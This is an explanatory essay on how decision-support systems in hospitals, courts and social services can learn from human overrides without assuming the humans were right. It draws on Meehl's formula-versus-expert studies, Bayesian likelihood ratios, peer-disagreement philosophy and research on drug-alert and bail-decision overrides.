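# Learning from human overrides without assuming the humans were right

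## What an override is and why it does not settle who was right

In hospitals, courts and child-protection agencies, software now helps make many decisions. It recommends an action based on the recorded facts of a case, and a person then follows the recommendation or overrides it by doing something else. The record of an override shows that the person and the software disagreed, but not which had the better answer, and often nobody ever finds out. This makes it hard to use such records to improve the software, even though they show which recommendations experts rejected. Research on learning from overrides covers how far to believe a person who departs from advice, how to check whether they were right, and how to train software on corrections when some of them are mistakes. It draws on medicine, law, economics and machine learning, and includes a dispute, now about a century old, over whether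 experts predict better than formulas.

A *system* is the algorithm, rule or robot controller that makes a recommendation or acts by default. An *override* is a human decision that replaces the system's recommendation, and an *acceptance* is a human decision to let the recommendation stand. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each kind of case. The system has a policy, and a doctor has one in a looser sense.

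In an invented example used from here on, a hospital has a tool that advises emergency doctors on whom to admit and whom to send home. The tool advises sending 1,000 patients home. The doctors accept that advice for 800 and override it for the other 200, whom they admit. Of the 800 who go home, 24 (3%) suffer a serious event.

An *outcome* is what happened after a decision, measured by a stated standard, which here is whether the patient suffered a serious event. A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened under the decision the doctors did not take. The hospital knows how each of the 200 admitted patients fared in a bed, but not how the same patient would have fared at home. Its records are equally consistent with all 200 coming to harm at home and with none of them doing so. For the 800 patients sent home, nobody knows how many of the 24 serious events a hospital bed would have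 prevented.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer for a case, as opposed to someone's judgement of it. Whether a patient needed admission depends on what would have happened both on the ward and at home. A patient who recovered on the ward needed the bed if they would have collapsed at home, but not if they would have done equally well there. Only one of these outcomes happens, so it is evidence about the ground truth but usually does not establish it. The doctor's decision to admit is even further from the ground truth because it is an opinion formed before any outcome existed.

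### Three ways to read the 200 overrides

The simplest reading is that the doctors were right. The hospital then treats each override as a corrected answer and trains its tool to reproduce it, so the tool leans towards admission when a similar patient next arrives. But on this reading the doctors' 800 acceptances were correct too, including the 24 that ended badly, so the tool also learns to keep sending such patients home.

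Another reading is that the tool's advice was sound and the doctors failed to comply, a lapse to be prevented. A learning system built on this assumption discards the 200 cases, or uses them only to predict which doctors will ignore it next, while the hospital tries to change the doctors' behavior. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reject this view outright in *Learning from Disagreement*. They describe it as the usual attitude in medicine, where studies of drug-safety alerts report override rates from 46% to 96%.

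A system can also treat an override as evidence of unknown strength. It then shifts its estimate for that kind of patient by an amount that depends on who overrode it, why, and how similar overrides have turned out. The shift could be large or close to zero, and it could even go in the opposite direction if the doctor's hunches are reliably wrong. The other two readings are special cases. Treating doctors as right gives every override the maximum strength, and treating them as non-compliant gives every override a strength of zero.

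Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that recommends that primary-care doctors start certain heart-failure patients on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drug. Of 50 doctors, 35 override the recommendation because they doubt their own skill in starting the drug. A system that treated overrides as correct answers would stop recommending it, although the recommendation was good and the doctors needed help carrying it out. A system that ignored overrides would keep making this good recommendation, but it would also keep making a bad one if the 35 doctors had noticed a real problem. Since the number of overrides is the same in both cases, it cannot show whether the doctors were right. Singh and colleagues therefore want each record to include the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the clinician's identity, the payment arrangement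 and the later outcome. They propose this as a framework and have not yet reported tests of its predictions.

### What a copy of human decisions would inherit

The first objection to treating overrides as correct answers is that human decisions are noisy. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the system's prediction as f(X), a function of the recorded facts alone. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts that the system cannot see and ε for things that sway the judge but should not, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. For example, Eren and Mocan (2018) reported that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. A system that treats every sentence as a correct answer learns from the effect of those losses as well as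 from the law.

Noise in human decisions is a milder problem than bias because it tends to average out. A system trained on thousands of decisions by many judges will smooth out most of their random errors and may be more consistent than any one of them. But if most doctors underrate the same symptom in the same group of patients, more data will only make the system reproduce that error more precisely. Agreement among experts does not solve this problem. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from experts' decisions where the experts are consistent and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. They concede that consistency may come from shared false beliefs, and that the data alone cannot rule this out unless one assumes that the experts were aiming only at the recorded outcome.

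People who override a tool often have goals other than the outcome it predicts. A judge may detain someone for deterrence or retribution, when the tool predicts only whether the person will miss a court date or commit a crime. A doctor whose employer earns a fee for every visit may refer a heart patient to a specialist partly because the referral brings in billable appointments and removes a risk of blame. That referral may be right given the doctor's goals, but those goals include more than the patient's medical need. A system trained on such overrides would partly predict billing, while its users believed that it predicted medical need.

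This gets worse if the hospital then measures the retrained tool by how often doctors agree with it, because every error the tool copied from them will count as a success.

### What people can see and systems cannot

The best argument for trusting the doctors is that they may have had *private information*, meaning facts that they could see and the system could not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from emergency medicine. Doctors use nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, to compute the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk for patients with bleeding in the gut. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A patient who has had little contact with the health service may have no record of taking them, but a doctor can find out by asking.

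This is a stronger argument than an appeal to experience. Any rule that works on patient records will give the same recommendation for two patients with identical records, no matter how sophisticated it is or how much data went into it. A doctor who can tell the two patients apart contributes something that no rule using only those records could.

Private information can also concern the aim of the decision, so a person who overrides a model to pursue a different aim is not always wrong to do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a hotline for reports of child abuse, where a deployed model scored each call by the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from the home. The call workers consistently treated some cases as high-risk that the model did not. A child can be in danger, and a family can need help, even if the child is never removed. The workers were pursuing the agency's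 aim, which the model's score did not measure.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have long asked whether extra facts of this kind make people better predictors. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared judgements that specialists form in their heads (clinical prediction) with calculations from past rates (statistical or actuarial prediction). He found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, most of them on success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis. In all but one, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the calculation did about as well as the clinician or better. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made the case again in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, published in *Science* in 1989. In 1996, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal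 (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula predicted better in 64 of them, the two were roughly level in 64, and the clinician predicted better in 8.

These results count against relying on private information, because in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had everything that went into the formula and more. Theodore Sarbin's study of Minnesota freshmen is typical. A clerk predicted each student's grades from two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had the same two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The two methods did equally well for the women, but for the men the clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35.

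Meehl nonetheless supplied the standard example of a justified override, in which a rare fact outweighs a formula that is usually right. In the version retold in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. No table has a row for broken legs, because few people in the data had one, but anyone who knows about the leg should lower the estimate to nearly zero.

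Meehl accepted the clinician's point but asked how often clinicians are right when they say "this one is different." That claim is a kind of prediction, and its accuracy can be measured. A broken leg is easy to verify and nearly settles the question. Most grounds for an override are softer (the patient looks unwell, the story does not add up), and people can find them wherever they look. In a study by Melton that Meehl's survey included, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction beforehand, their own forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula's. The result was of borderline significance, but the study is the closest thing to a test of overrides in the early literature.

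Recht argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee that the formula will generally win. Let q(x) be the share of people with record x who go on to have the event. Suppose that everyone with the same record must get the same prediction, and that the winner is whoever has the best average score. Then the best prediction depends only on q(x) and the scoring rule, and under the common squared-error score it is q(x) itself. A clinician who works from x alone can at best match a good estimate of q(x). The argument does not cover a clinician who can tell which people with record x have broken legs.

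### Worse on average is a different question

An organisation can use comparisons like Meehl's to choose between an expert and a formula if one of them must decide every case. But an organisation that already has a system and a record of overrides wants to know whether the human decision adds anything once the system's recommendation is known. The central question in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) is whether human judgement improves the best algorithm that the organisation could feasibly use.

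An expert can have useful information that the system lacks and still predict less accurately than the system, as in a small model from Alur and colleagues' 2023 paper. In a version of that model without the random noise, the quantity to predict is Y = X + U. The record contains X, which is 3 or −3. Only the expert can see U, which is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The system predicts X, so it always misses by 1. The expert sees both X and U but uses only their signs, predicting sign(X) + sign(U), where sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. That prediction always misses by 2. Yet subtracting sign(X) from the expert's prediction gives U, and adding U to the system's prediction gives Y exactly.

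A second, worse expert knows nothing about U and predicts sign(X). This expert is off by 3 half the time and by 1 the other half, which again averages 2. The two experts therefore have the same average error, even though only the first can supply the missing information about U.

Something similar happens in real emergency rooms. Alur and colleagues examined 3,617 patients with gut bleeding. Doctors admitted 86% of them, and in 55% of cases the decision matched what the patient turned out to need. A rule that admitted everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford Score above 2 would have matched in 66% of cases, while still catching 97% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, compared with the doctors' 99%. The researchers then paired patients whose nine inputs were identical and checked how swapping the decisions within each pair would change the number of errors. Of 1,000 pairs, the swap would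 have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2, a split that chance alone would almost never produce. In nearly every pair where the choice mattered, the doctors had admitted the right one of two patients with the same score.

These were ordinary admission decisions that the researchers later compared with the score, so they were not strictly overrides. "Adverse outcome" also included urgent hospital treatment, which a patient at home cannot receive. To make up for that, the researchers counted readmissions within 30 days, and they note that specialists, not the admitting doctors, usually decided on the treatment. The finding still shows that being less accurate overall does not mean having nothing to add.

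An average over many people can also hide differences between them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

Even if the doctors in the invented hospital would do worse than the tool at sorting all 1,000 patients on their own, we could infer little from that about the 200 they picked out as exceptions. Those patients may mostly be broken-leg cases, or the doctors may have replaced a better forecast with a worse one, as Melton's counsellors did. Meehl's remedy was to count correct predictions, but doing that for these 200 requires knowing how they would have fared at home, which the hospital's records don't show.

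## How much one override should change a belief

Suppose the invented hospital knew, though its records don't show it, that 40 (4%) of the 1,000 patients whom the tool advised sending home would suffer a serious event there. Doctors override the tool for 16 of those 40 (40%) and for 184 of the other 960 (19.2%). These figures match the records, which show 200 overrides in total and 24 patients harmed, the same number as the endangered patients whom the doctors sent home. Estimating such rates without this knowledge is a separate and harder problem, but a hospital that knew the rates could calculate exactly how much evidence of danger an override provides.

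Before any doctor has seen the patient, the estimated risk at home is 4%. It is 8% (16 in 200) among patients the doctors admit and 3% (24 in 800) among those they send home. So an override doubles the estimated risk, and an acceptance lowers it by a quarter.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers from the rates alone. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 4% risk is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The rule is then:

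new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that this patient would have an event at home, and the observation is that the doctor overrode the tool. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.192, or about 2.1. The starting probability of 4% is equivalent to odds of 1/24. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives 0.087, which is a probability of 0.087 / 1.087, or 8%. If the doctor accepts instead, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.808, or about 0.74, which lowers the probability from 4% to 3%.

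Any given override has only an 8% chance of being right, even though the doctors are right about 792 patients in 1,000, or 79%. This counts an admission as right if the patient would have had an event at home, and a discharge as right if not. The two percentages differ so much because only 40 of the 1,000 patients are in danger, so even a modest rate of false alarms among the other 960 produces far more alarms than those 40 could.

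The overrides can still be reasonable. Suppose admission would prevent the event, and a missed event is 20 times as bad as a needless admission. Admission is then worthwhile once the risk passes 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The tool's 4% estimate is below that threshold, and the 8% risk after an override is above it. Sending the patient home was good advice given the recorded facts, but the doctor's additional information justified admission, even though more than nine in ten such admissions turn out to be unnecessary.

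The example gives every patient the same starting risk. A real tool would start from each patient's own risk, and the same ratio of 2.1 would raise a 1% risk to about 2% and a 20% risk to about 34%. Even this calculation assumes doctors are equally good at telling patients apart at every level of risk, which may well be false.

### What different doctors' overrides are worth

The ratio depends on the gap between a doctor's two override rates. Here are the hospital's doctors beside three other invented ones, with a starting risk of 4% in each case.

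| Doctor | Overrides among patients who would have an event | Overrides among the rest | Likelihood ratio of an override | Risk after an override | Risk after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's doctors | 40% | 19.2% | 2.1 | 8% | 3% |
| Overrides both groups equally | 20% | 20% | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Reliably wrong | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 2% | 4.5% |
| Seldom overrides | 10% | 1% | 10 | 29% | 3.6% |

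The doctor who overrides 20% of both groups supplies no evidence, however senior they are. Seniority matters only if senior doctors' two rates are further apart. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a philosophy paper on doubting one's own faculties, makes the same calculation for an instrument that reads correctly with probability r. If the starting probability is p, a positive reading changes it to pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)), which equals p when r is one half. So if someone is 80% sure that a wall is red, looks at it, and then learns that their colour vision is no better than chance, they should go back to 80%, not 50%.

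A doctor whose overrides are consistently wrong is more useful than one whose overrides are random, because the tool can treat each override as evidence against the doctor's conclusion and lower its estimate. The hospital would need many cases before doing that, since a short run of bad luck looks much the same as consistent error.

An override from the doctor who seldom overrides should change a belief the most, but this doctor catches only 4 of the 40 endangered patients. A doctor's overrides can have a high likelihood ratio, and so deserve attention, even if the doctor prevents little harm.

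### When a second doctor agrees

Suppose another doctor with the hospital's usual error rates also wants to admit the patient. If the two doctors reached their views independently, the tool can multiply the odds by 2.1 twice, which gives odds of 0.18 and a risk of about 15%. If the second doctor only signed what the first had written, the risk stays at 8%.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out the general condition while asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger number. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a hypothesis H. Their joint likelihood ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by this one:

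P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

A guru's blind follower agrees with the guru with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector."

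Most colleagues fall in between. A doctor who reads the earlier note might then join the override for 90% of the patients who are in danger and 70% of those who are not. The extra ratio is 0.90 / 0.70, or about 1.3, which raises the estimated risk from 8% to 10%.

The two doctors' decisions must be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient is in danger, one doctor's decision doesn't help predict the other's. Competent doctors will still agree more often than chance because both respond to the same danger, but at the hospital's error rates the effect is small. An independent colleague would override for 20% of all patients and for 21% of those for whom the other doctor had already overridden. If the hospital found that the second figure was 60%, most of the agreement would have to come from something else, such as shared training, the same misleading cue or the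 note itself.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 relies on the same condition. If jurors choose between two verdicts, and each is more likely than not to be right and makes mistakes independently of the others, a majority is right more often than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated". From premises they think defensible, they prove a theorem with a more modest conclusion, that large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. If ten doctors have all read the same faulty blood test, they are likely to make the same mistake, and adding ninety more who have read it would hardly help.

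Condorcet's other premise, that each juror is more likely right than wrong, also fails for the hospital's endangered patients. Each doctor overrides for only 40% of them, so a majority vote among many independent doctors would send nearly all of them home. Multiplying the doctors' ratios avoids this. If four of ten independent doctors override and six accept, the combined ratio is about 3.2, which raises the risk to 12% despite the majority for discharge. If the doctors differed in skill, their decisions would need different weights.

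### People as thermometers

This arithmetic treats doctors' beliefs like thermometer readings, as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether we should treat our own beliefs the same way. If so, it seems that we shouldn't trust our own conviction over someone else's unless we already have reason to think we are more reliable. White draws on probability theory to suggest that this problem may be less serious than it looks.

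At the hospital, the tool is in White's position, and its recommendation is one more reading. Elga's argument in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) implies that this reading deserves no extra weight in the tool's own calculations. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and at first consider each other equally good at it. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that the other was the worse judge, without having learned the result of a single race. Elga finds this absurd and infers that equals deserve equal weight. A hospital would make the same mistake if it graded doctors by their agreement with the tool. Every override would count as a doctor's error, so the tool would look better the more often doctors disagreed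 with it.

Under the full version of Elga's equal weight rule, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself beforehand of being right in such a disagreement, setting aside your reasoning about the case itself. This does not always mean meeting halfway. When a doctor overrides the invented tool, the tool's prediction that the patient would be fine at home is correct 92% of the time. Elga's rule therefore gives 92% confidence in the prediction, as Bayes' rule does, and the doctor is not the tool's equal in Elga's sense.

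How much an override counts should also depend on the conditions in which it was made. In Elga's example, a friend can't think straight in hot weather, so the friend's dissent on a hot day should count for less. A hospital with enough data could likewise keep a separate ratio for decisions made at the end of a night shift. Under Elga's rule, if a friend has been wrong often enough on related questions, that friend's disagreement should make you more confident.

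Elga says he has no general answer to how one should rate an adviser. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. A doctor's decision to send a patient home can be checked this way, by whether the patient stays well or collapses, but a decision to admit can't be, because nobody sees how the patient would have done at home.

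### Whether reasons should count too

Unlike a thermometer, a doctor can often explain a judgement. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favour their own. But in that case the readings are the only evidence. Two jurors who have sat through the same trial have the testimony as well as each other's verdicts, and Kelly argues against Elga that the testimony should still count after they discover they disagree. He calls this the Total Evidence View. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, raises a related worry about the idea that people should simply match their confidence to their estimated reliability. On one version of this idea, nearly anyone who does this counts as rational, however badly they have read the evidence.

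The objection is a good one against a hospital that stores only the fact of an override. If a tool's only information is that a doctor's overrides have a likelihood ratio of 2.1, it will raise the risk to 8% whether the doctor had a vague hunch or had found the medical equivalent of Meehl's broken leg. But the objection doesn't apply to Bayes' rule, because a reason is a further observation with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose the doctor writes that the patient takes blood thinners, which are three times as common among patients who would have an event as among the rest. The odds go from 1:24 to 1:8, and the risk rises to 11%.

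The tool must not then multiply by 2.1 again. That would raise the risk to 21% and, if the doctor overrode only because of the drug, count the same fact twice. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an online essay, explains that knowing the probability given an expert's opinion and the probability given an argument is not enough to work out the probability given both. Once the argument is fully known, the standing of the person who made it matters much less. If the doctor also noticed something that never reached the note, the override still provides some additional evidence, and the risk probably lies between 11% and 21%.

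Reasons are also harder to use than this example suggests. A pharmacist can confirm a prescription for blood thinners, but nobody can confirm from the notes that the patient "looked wrong." Goldman makes a similar distinction between statements that outsiders can check and statements that only experts can, and thinks the second kind makes up a large part of most expert arguments. A layperson can still notice which expert answers the other's objections, but Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. A hospital that weighted overrides by how well doctors justified them might give the most weight to the doctors who write best.

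### When intuition earns trust

People can be right without being able to say why. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of neonatal intensive-care nurses who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they did it. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A hospital that ignored unexplained overrides would have missed these nurses' warnings.

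As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After each interview and field test, he felt strongly that he knew how the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt the same way after learning this. He named this the "illusion of validity."

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied its successes, for example among fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept that a person's intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and when the person has had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice and prompt feedback. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right.

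These conditions help when a hospital has too little data to estimate a doctor's ratio and has to start from a guess. A blood test would soon confirm or contradict the nurses' suspicion. Emergency doctors may hear about a patient who went home and collapsed, but they rarely find out that an admission was needless. Hearing only about missed dangers teaches a doctor to admit more people, which can raise both override rates without widening the gap between them. A cautious starting guess for hunches about discharge would therefore be a ratio not far above 1.

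Inconsistency moves the ratio towards 1 even when the skill is real. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. The clinicians had only the test scores, so they had no private information that the formula lacked, and the formula applied their habits without day-to-day variation. If half of the invented doctors' decisions depended on something irrelevant, such as how busy the ward was, and in that half they overrode 20% of the time whatever the patient's condition, their two override rates would become 30% and 19.6%. The ratio would fall to about 1.5, and an override would raise the estimated risk from 4% to 6% instead of 8%.

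## Recording overrides and finding out why people disagreed

The likelihood ratio of 2.1 in the invented hospital averages over every reason its doctors had for overriding the tool. A doctor may have admitted one of the 200 patients because of a drug missing from the record, which would be a reason to add that drug to the tool's data. If the doctor admitted another because nobody was free to drive them home, that override provides no medical information for improving the tool. In both cases, the hospital's records show only a recommendation to discharge followed by an admission.

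### Five causes of an override

Singh and colleagues propose five causes of overrides and match each to the part of a learning system it should change. Most of their examples concern SGLT2 inhibitors, heart-failure drugs that many of the hypothetical doctors were nervous about starting.

Sometimes the clinician has context that the system lacks. For example, a patient may mention that they have stopped taking their medication when the chart doesn't show it. The system then needs a way to take in that fact, but its advice for patients who do take their medication may be fine. In other cases the clinician has the same facts but weighs them differently, as when an experienced internist decides against the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6. Singh and colleagues class this as clinical judgement and give such overrides full weight in revising the system's estimate of which treatment is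 better.

A clinician can also agree with the advice but not follow it. A clinician who has no time to counsel the patient at this visit may wait until next week. Singh and colleagues call this a workflow override and would drop it from the training data. If the clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug, the cause is protocol, and the system should learn the clinic's rule without changing its estimate of the drug's value. The remaining cause is a lack of skill or confidence, as when a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist to be safe. This should change the system's estimate of what that clinician can do unaided, and the system could show a dosing schedule and the relevant blood results beside its advice. Singh and colleagues also use the skill estimates to decide how much each clinician's overrides count in training.

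In their potassium example, a system could easily pick the wrong cause. If the blood result reached the doctor after the system had made its recommendation, the override is a case of missing context. A system that treated it as a difference of judgement would lower its estimate of the drug for everyone with a similar record, including patients whose potassium is normal.

Clinicians don't label their overrides by cause, so the system has to infer the cause. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at what the clinician did instead, their past overrides, how skilled colleagues respond to the same recommendation, and any stated reason. Changing the dose of the same drug suggests that the cause was context or judgement, while switching to a different course of care suggests protocol or skill. In their illustrative figures, experienced internists override the advice 15% of the time, mid-career nurse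 practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. They would attribute this mainly to a difference in skill, but the same pattern would appear if the nurse practitioners saw patients for whom the drug was less suitable.

The classification is also somewhat circular. Attributing an override to a lack of skill requires knowing that the recommendation was good, which is one of the things overrides were supposed to help establish. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose checking the result against patient outcomes. They developed the classification from work at a single deployment, and no tests of it or the rest of their framework have been published yet.

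### Disagreeing about aims

A doctor may accept a system's risk estimate but disagree with its recommendation, even when both have the same facts. The invented tool's 4% risk falls below the 4.8% cut-off for admission, which treats a missed event as 20 times as bad as a needless admission. A doctor who thinks it is 30 times as bad has a cut-off of 1 in 31, or about 3.2%, and would admit the patient while accepting the 4% estimate. If the tool treated this override as evidence of higher risk and raised its estimate to 8%, it would replace a correct figure with a wrong one. The disagreement is only about the cut-off, which the hospital should settle openly instead of letting the tool's recommendations shift towards those of the doctors who override it most.

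A judge who wants fewer releases overall poses the same problem for a system that advises on bail. A judge who differs from the system only in the cut-off will treat defendants with identical scores alike. If the judge releases one and detains another, a different cut-off can't fully explain the decisions. The judge may have private information or another aim, or may be inconsistent.

Aims can conflict in kind as well as in degree. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes public services whose official policy puts the most vulnerable household first, while agencies judge their caseworkers by results such as how many households stay housed. The most vulnerable household is not always the one that would benefit most, so a caseworker who gives the only place to a less vulnerable household may still agree with everything the system has calculated about both.

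### Payment and the fear of being sued

When a clinic earns a fee for every visit, the incentive to refer patients is hard to detect in any one doctor's decisions. Singh and colleagues expect a doctor to treat two similar heart patients alike even if one patient's insurer pays by the visit and the other's pays for results. Payment acts more slowly, through the staff and skills an organisation develops. A clinic that has always relied on referrals may have no pharmacist to help adjust doses, and its doctors may never have learned to start the drug themselves. Comparing one doctor's patients under different insurers could therefore show no effect of payment even if payment had shaped the doctor's whole practice. Singh and colleagues would compare organisations, although skill and payment tend to vary together across them.

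Fear of a lawsuit can make a doctor accept advice that they think is wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases that researchers put to mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist saw no bleeding on a brain scan, although an AI system had flagged it, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time. In another case, about a missed lung cancer, they did so 78.7% of the time. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist or when they learned the AI's error rate. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that such American findings conflict with the common view that fear of malpractice claims discourages doctors from following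 AI.

*Nature Health* published a related experiment in March 2026. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, says 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case. According to Penn State, whose staff took part in the research, how a doctor worked with AI affected how liable people thought the doctor was. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict what would happen in real cases.

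A radiologist who knows about these results has a reason to accept an AI's warning and order another scan, whatever they saw on the first one. At the invented hospital, where the tool recommends discharge, the same fear of being sued would probably produce more overrides, since a patient who collapses at home seems more likely to sue than one who spends an unnecessary night on a ward. Changes in the law could alter these incentives. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on November 9, 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for doctors who decline to follow AI recommendations. If lawmakers agree, override rates could shift without any change in what doctors know or how good the systems are.

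### When overrides are scarce

People may also let bad advice stand because they can override only so often. Beds run out, and managers start asking questions. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to spend over a fixed number of periods. In each period the caseworker sees how much good an override would do and either spends one or saves it. The best rule is to override only if the gain is at least

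V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total welfare the caseworker can expect to achieve, τ is the number of periods left, counting the present one, and k is the number of overrides left. The difference between the two terms is what an override would be worth if the caseworker saved it.

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two periods. In half of all cases the recommendation is already the best choice, and in the other half an override would gain 10 points on average. Saving the override is worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it in the first period only for a gain of 5 or more. If the gain is 3, the caseworker should accept the recommendation in the first period, despite knowing that it is the worse choice, but override it in the second. So an acceptance doesn't always mean agreement, and how much we can learn from it depends on how many overrides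 the person has left.

Pokharel and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of cases, multiplying every possible gain by the same number leaves the override rate unchanged, because the threshold changes in proportion. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that the stakes are high. The rate depends on how the gains are spread out. If a few cases offer enormous gains, the caseworker should wait for them, but if most gains are similar, waiting has little benefit.

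They compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. No system advised the caseworkers, so the researchers fitted a decision tree to predict placements from 34 facts about each household, and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. Some of these "overrides" may only be cases that the tree got wrong.

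Even so, the overrides varied with the number of places available. For every 4.4 additional households (one standard deviation) that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would place a household in a shelter against the tree's prediction fell by 19%. The odds of an override in the other direction rose by 10%, though that result was marginally significant. A system trained on these decisions without data on free places might attribute the difference to the households themselves.

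The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. Caseworkers might be spending a weekly allowance early, as the model predicts when gains are similar, but harder cases might also pile up over the weekend. Pokharel and colleagues can't separate these explanations and treat the pattern as descriptive.

### Drug alerts and the people who review them

The largest body of evidence on overrides comes from software that warns doctors about the drugs they are ordering. Much of this software applies fixed rules, such as warning when two drugs are dangerous together. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates of 46% to 96%, the range that Singh and colleagues cite. More recent figures are similar. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by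 Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92.2%) in 2020.

Either careless doctors or useless alerts could produce override rates like these. To find out which was responsible, researchers asked pharmacists, doctors or nurses to read patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate, usually using criteria based on guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, from 27% to 87.5% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

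The low end of the overall range comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts, and reviewers approved 85 of the 289 overrides they examined. In most of the approved cases, the patient's kidney function had fallen below the drug's limit only temporarily.

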